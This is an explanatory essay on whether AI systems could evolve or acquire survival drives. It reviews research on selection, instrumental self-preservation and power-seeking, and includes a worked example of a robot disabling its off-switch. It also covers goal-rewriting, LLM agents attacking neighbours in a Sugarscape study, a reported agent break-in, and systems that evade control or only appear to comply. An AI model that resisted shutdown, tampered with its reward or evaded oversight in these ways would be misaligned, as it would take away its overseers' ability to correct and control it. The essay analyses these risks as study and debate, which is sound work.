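*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, draws the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The three are more worried about breeding than Boudry and Friederich are. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, farm animals became easier to control because breeders selected traits that didn't help the animals escape. Higher milk yield, for example, doesn't help a cow escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

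Müller and his colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They don't think a system has to be clever to be dangerous. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates the behavior of mammals without having a brain.

After Boudry published a reply, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that people will be able to judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have less than a 10% chance of showing any failure. In 100 million uses, the same model would fail about 1,000 times. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dangerous fault in one dog affects only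 that dog and perhaps its puppies, whereas a fault in a model is present in every copy from the start.

The two sides also disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They grant that this ability didn't evolve. Copying alone also isn't enough for selection. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate, so there are no differences to select among. For selection to occur, AI systems would have to keep making copies with inherited differences for many generations without people stopping them. Even then, if the systems were intelligent enough to plan their own changes, the process might look more like engineering than blind selection.

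In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think regulators need a measurable way to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to require controls. Boudry accepts that AI systems which "go feral" and compete without human supervision could gravely endanger people, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. So the dispute is mainly about whether AI systems will escape domestication, and much less about what would happen if they did.

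### Goals that make survival useful

An intelligent system might try to escape selection by hiding its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich object that such a system would have to be selfish already, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. But a system could have reasons to stay in operation without being selfish.

Staying in operation is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve other goals. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro concluded that AI systems will have a strong drive towards self-preservation unless somebody builds them differently, and neither his claim nor Russell's depends on evolution.

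The length of the task matters a lot. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each hour that someone will switch a robot off, and that disabling the switch would reduce the robot's chance of finishing by 5%, perhaps because it might damage itself. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing a task of $t$ hours is

$$0.99^{\,t}.$$

If the robot leaves the switch working, its chance of finishing a one-hour task without interruption is 99%, so disabling the switch would be a mistake. For a 100-hour task the chance is only 37%, and a robot whose only goal was to finish the task would disable the switch. The break-even point is just over five hours. Systems that work on longer tasks therefore have a stronger reason to resist interruption, even if their purpose is the same.

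The example depends on several assumptions:

- The robot chooses actions by their effect on a future result.
- It knows about the switch and can do something about it.
- Its goal gives no weight to letting people switch it off.
- Nobody else would finish the task in its place.

The last assumption often fails for software. If an identical copy will take over, switching the system off does not set back the task. The argument therefore predicts something closer to a manager's concern that a project should continue than to an animal's fear of death. It also predicts that the robot will stop trying to preserve itself once the coffee has arrived, unless it has something else to do.

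The same reasoning applies to money, computing time and allies, which are useful for many purposes. An agent that needs scarce resources has a reason to compete for them, but also to cooperate when that gets more done. It values neither competition nor cooperation for its own sake, so which it chooses depends on its situation.

Alexander Turner and his colleagues have put the idea that many different goals favour power into mathematical form, and a simple count shows why one might expect it. Suppose that the world can end up in any of ten states. A robot that lets someone switch it off gets one particular state, while a robot that stays on can bring about any of the other nine. If its goal ranks the ten states in random order, the chance that its favourite requires staying on is

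$$1 - \tfrac{1}{10} = 90\%.$$

With 1,000 possible states, the chance is 99.9%. This resembles the force towards more possible futures that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed, but it comes from an agent pursuing a goal and requires no new physical force.

A count of possible goals gives a probability only if training picks goals at random, which developers try hard to avoid. If they train a system to stop when told, they are aiming for one of the unusual goals that favour switching off. The count can't be used to predict how often they will succeed, but it does suggest that if they fail, the resulting goal will probably favour staying on. Quillette's article also objects that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking leads to motivation. A system can know that survival would help with a task and still do nothing to survive, if training hasn't taught it to act on such knowledge.

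Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise by itself that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had earlier cited a test as a sign that chatbots "want to survive like we do". In that test, however, the testers had told the chatbot to pursue one aim at all costs, which gave it the single overriding goal that the argument requires. They had also given it material explaining how it might survive by copying itself to another server.

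### A machine that rewrites its own goal

In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that evolved systems want to persist, because the ones that lacked this desire died out. But he thinks a designed system that became intelligent enough would find an easier way to satisfy its goal than doing the work.

His example is a puzzle in which a program slides numbered blocks into order. Its score after $n$ steps is

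$$u = \begin{cases} 100 - n & \text{if the blocks are in order} \\ -n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the shortest solution takes two steps, the best possible score is 98. But if the program can also change its own scoring rule, it can make the score infinite however the blocks are arranged, and then it has no reason to move them. Menezes argues that designers can't prevent this, because a superhuman intelligence could by definition get around any protection they thought of. He concludes that without evolutionary pressure, sufficiently advanced AI systems become inert.

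The argument depends on which rule the program uses to judge the change. Under the original rule, a program that spends its first step rewriting the rule scores −1, because the blocks are still out of order. If it judges plans by that rule, it will solve the puzzle for 98 points and leave the rule alone. It will rewrite the rule only if it is trying to get a high score regardless of what the score measures. Some AI systems may turn out to pursue scores this way, but intelligence alone doesn't make them do so.

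Even a system that cared only about its reading might not stay idle. If it wanted the reading to stay high, it would have a reason to protect the computer that stored it, so survival would again be an instrumental goal. Menezes's machine would stay inert only if it were indifferent to the future.

Menezes also thinks that protecting a system's goal too well could be dangerous, though this risk is speculative. The longer the system takes to find a way to rewrite its goal, the more time it has to start a population of evolving programs. Unlike designed minds, which he expects to stop, these programs would want to persist, and he expects them to compete with us.

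### What models learn from human writing

Language models may also pick up something like a survival instinct from their training data. People often write about escaping danger, guarding what they own and helping friends, and a model that learns to continue such writing may act in similar ways when it controls an agent. Evolution would then have shaped the model's behaviour indirectly, by shaping the people who wrote the text.

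Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested this in a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In their version, language models controlled the agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reproducing used 150, while a food source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Each agent could see only its surroundings, and it could send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described these rules and options but didn't tell the agents to survive.

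When food was plentiful, agents controlled by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a longer experiment with a limit of 60 agents, those controlled by GPT-4o shared a lot of energy and occasionally attacked one another.

The harshest test put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami also ran it with one added sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure from the north and warned them that the way there led through poison that would soon kill them. The results for eight models were:

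| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared | Went for treasure despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

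The "Shared" column gives results without the game sentence. Seven of the models always went for the treasure when there was a safe path to it, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time.

These percentages are less precise than they look. They are consistent with six trials per model and condition. If so, 83% means five attacks in six, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o could also be luck, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

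The results don't look like a single survival drive that some models have and others lack, though Masumori and Ikegami describe them as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour half the time to stay alive, yet always walked into the poison. GPT-4.1-mini usually avoided the poison but never attacked. Size alone doesn't explain the aggression, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also never attacked in these trials.

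Selection within the experiment can't explain the attacks, because the two agents didn't descend from successful killers. Selection by the companies that made the models might have played some part, but companies don't choose chatbots for their ability to kill neighbours on a grid.

Instrumental goals explain the poison test better than they explain the attacks. An agent that dies on the way can't fetch the treasure, so turning back may have been a sensible response to an impossible task. Agents controlled by the three models that always went ahead covered only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so many of them may have died before reaching the treasure. In the attack test, nobody had given the agents a goal that surviving would help them reach. A model might have inferred one, such as lasting as long as possible, because the rules read like those of a game.

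Imitation seems to explain the attacks best, and Masumori and Ikegami prefer that explanation. A list of rules about energy, death and killing resembles the beginning of many survival stories. One agent apologised to its neighbour before attacking it, as a character in such a story might. Imitation would also explain why a sentence about a game could matter, because the sentence changes which kind of story the model is continuing. The differences between companies' models probably also reflect their later training, since all of them learned from large amounts of human text.

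Drives that come from imitation could still be dangerous. An armed robot that shoots because it is imitating a character can do as much harm as one that shoots from instinct. But an imitated drive may be easier to change, if one sentence or some further training is enough to make an agent share instead of attack. To separate imitation from the other explanations, researchers could repeat the test with many more trials, and with agents that learned to act in the same world without any human text.

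METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) how AI agents broke into another company's systems that year. Such incidents don't by themselves show a survival drive, because an agent can break rules just to do better on a task.

### Whether dependence would make AI cooperative

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us, as we depend on "the lower animals". Agüera y Arcas also expects humans and AI to depend on each other, which would fit his view that many of life's advances came from partners that merged.

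Some evolutionary biologists take the possibility of a merger literally. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) argues that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into one integrated individual, with selection acting on the whole. An earlier article by Rainey, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes such a merger from a change in how information is stored and passed on. Some combinations of people and AI would have to last or spread better than others and pass on what made them successful, so daily reliance on AI would not be enough. Selection would then favour partners that worked well together, much as it favours mitochondria that serve their cells.

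Dependence doesn't guarantee kindness, however. People depend on chickens, which has made chickens numerous but done little else for most of them. Lo and Zhao therefore ask when selection would favour AI systems that benefit humans. In their model, a lineage of AI systems has many running copies, which share the same software and can all fail together. Some copies use part of their resources to help people, and others use everything to make more copies of themselves. Helping people in general gives a lineage no advantage, because rival lineages share the benefits. Helping becomes an advantage if people choose to restore the helpful copies after a failure.

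A simple version with invented numbers shows how this works. In nine generations out of ten, each selfish instance leaves 3 copies and each helpful one leaves 2. In the tenth, everything fails. People restore all the helpful instances, while a share $r$ of the selfish ones recovers, either because people misjudge them or because they can restore themselves. If a share $f$ of the lineage is helpful, its long-run growth rate is

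$$G = 0.9 \ln(3 - f) + 0.1 \ln\!\big(f + r(1 - f)\big).$$

If no selfish instances recover, the lineage grows fastest when 30% of its instances are helpful. The helpful instances act as insurance, like a desert plant's offspring that are suited to dry years. If a tenth of the selfish instances recover, the lineage grows fastest when 20% are helpful. If a quarter or more recover, it grows fastest when none are helpful, even though helpful instances still depend on people.

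Lo and Zhao find the same two weak points in their model. Selection stops favouring helpfulness if people often restore the wrong systems, or if AI systems can largely restore themselves. A growing AI population can also leave too little human help for each system. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little to keep the human population from declining.

People could enforce good behaviour by restricting AI systems that act selfishly. But when people misjudge how systems behave, very strong penalties can favour systems that evade control or only appear to comply. Lo and Zhao also find that good behaviour established this way gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it.

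The model's predictions about the future aren't based on data, but they make the hopeful view more precise. Mutual dependence favours cooperation if people can tell which AI systems help them and if those systems can't easily manage without people. This requires someone to check the systems. In the model, the people who check carry the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so selection can favour those who leave the checking to others.
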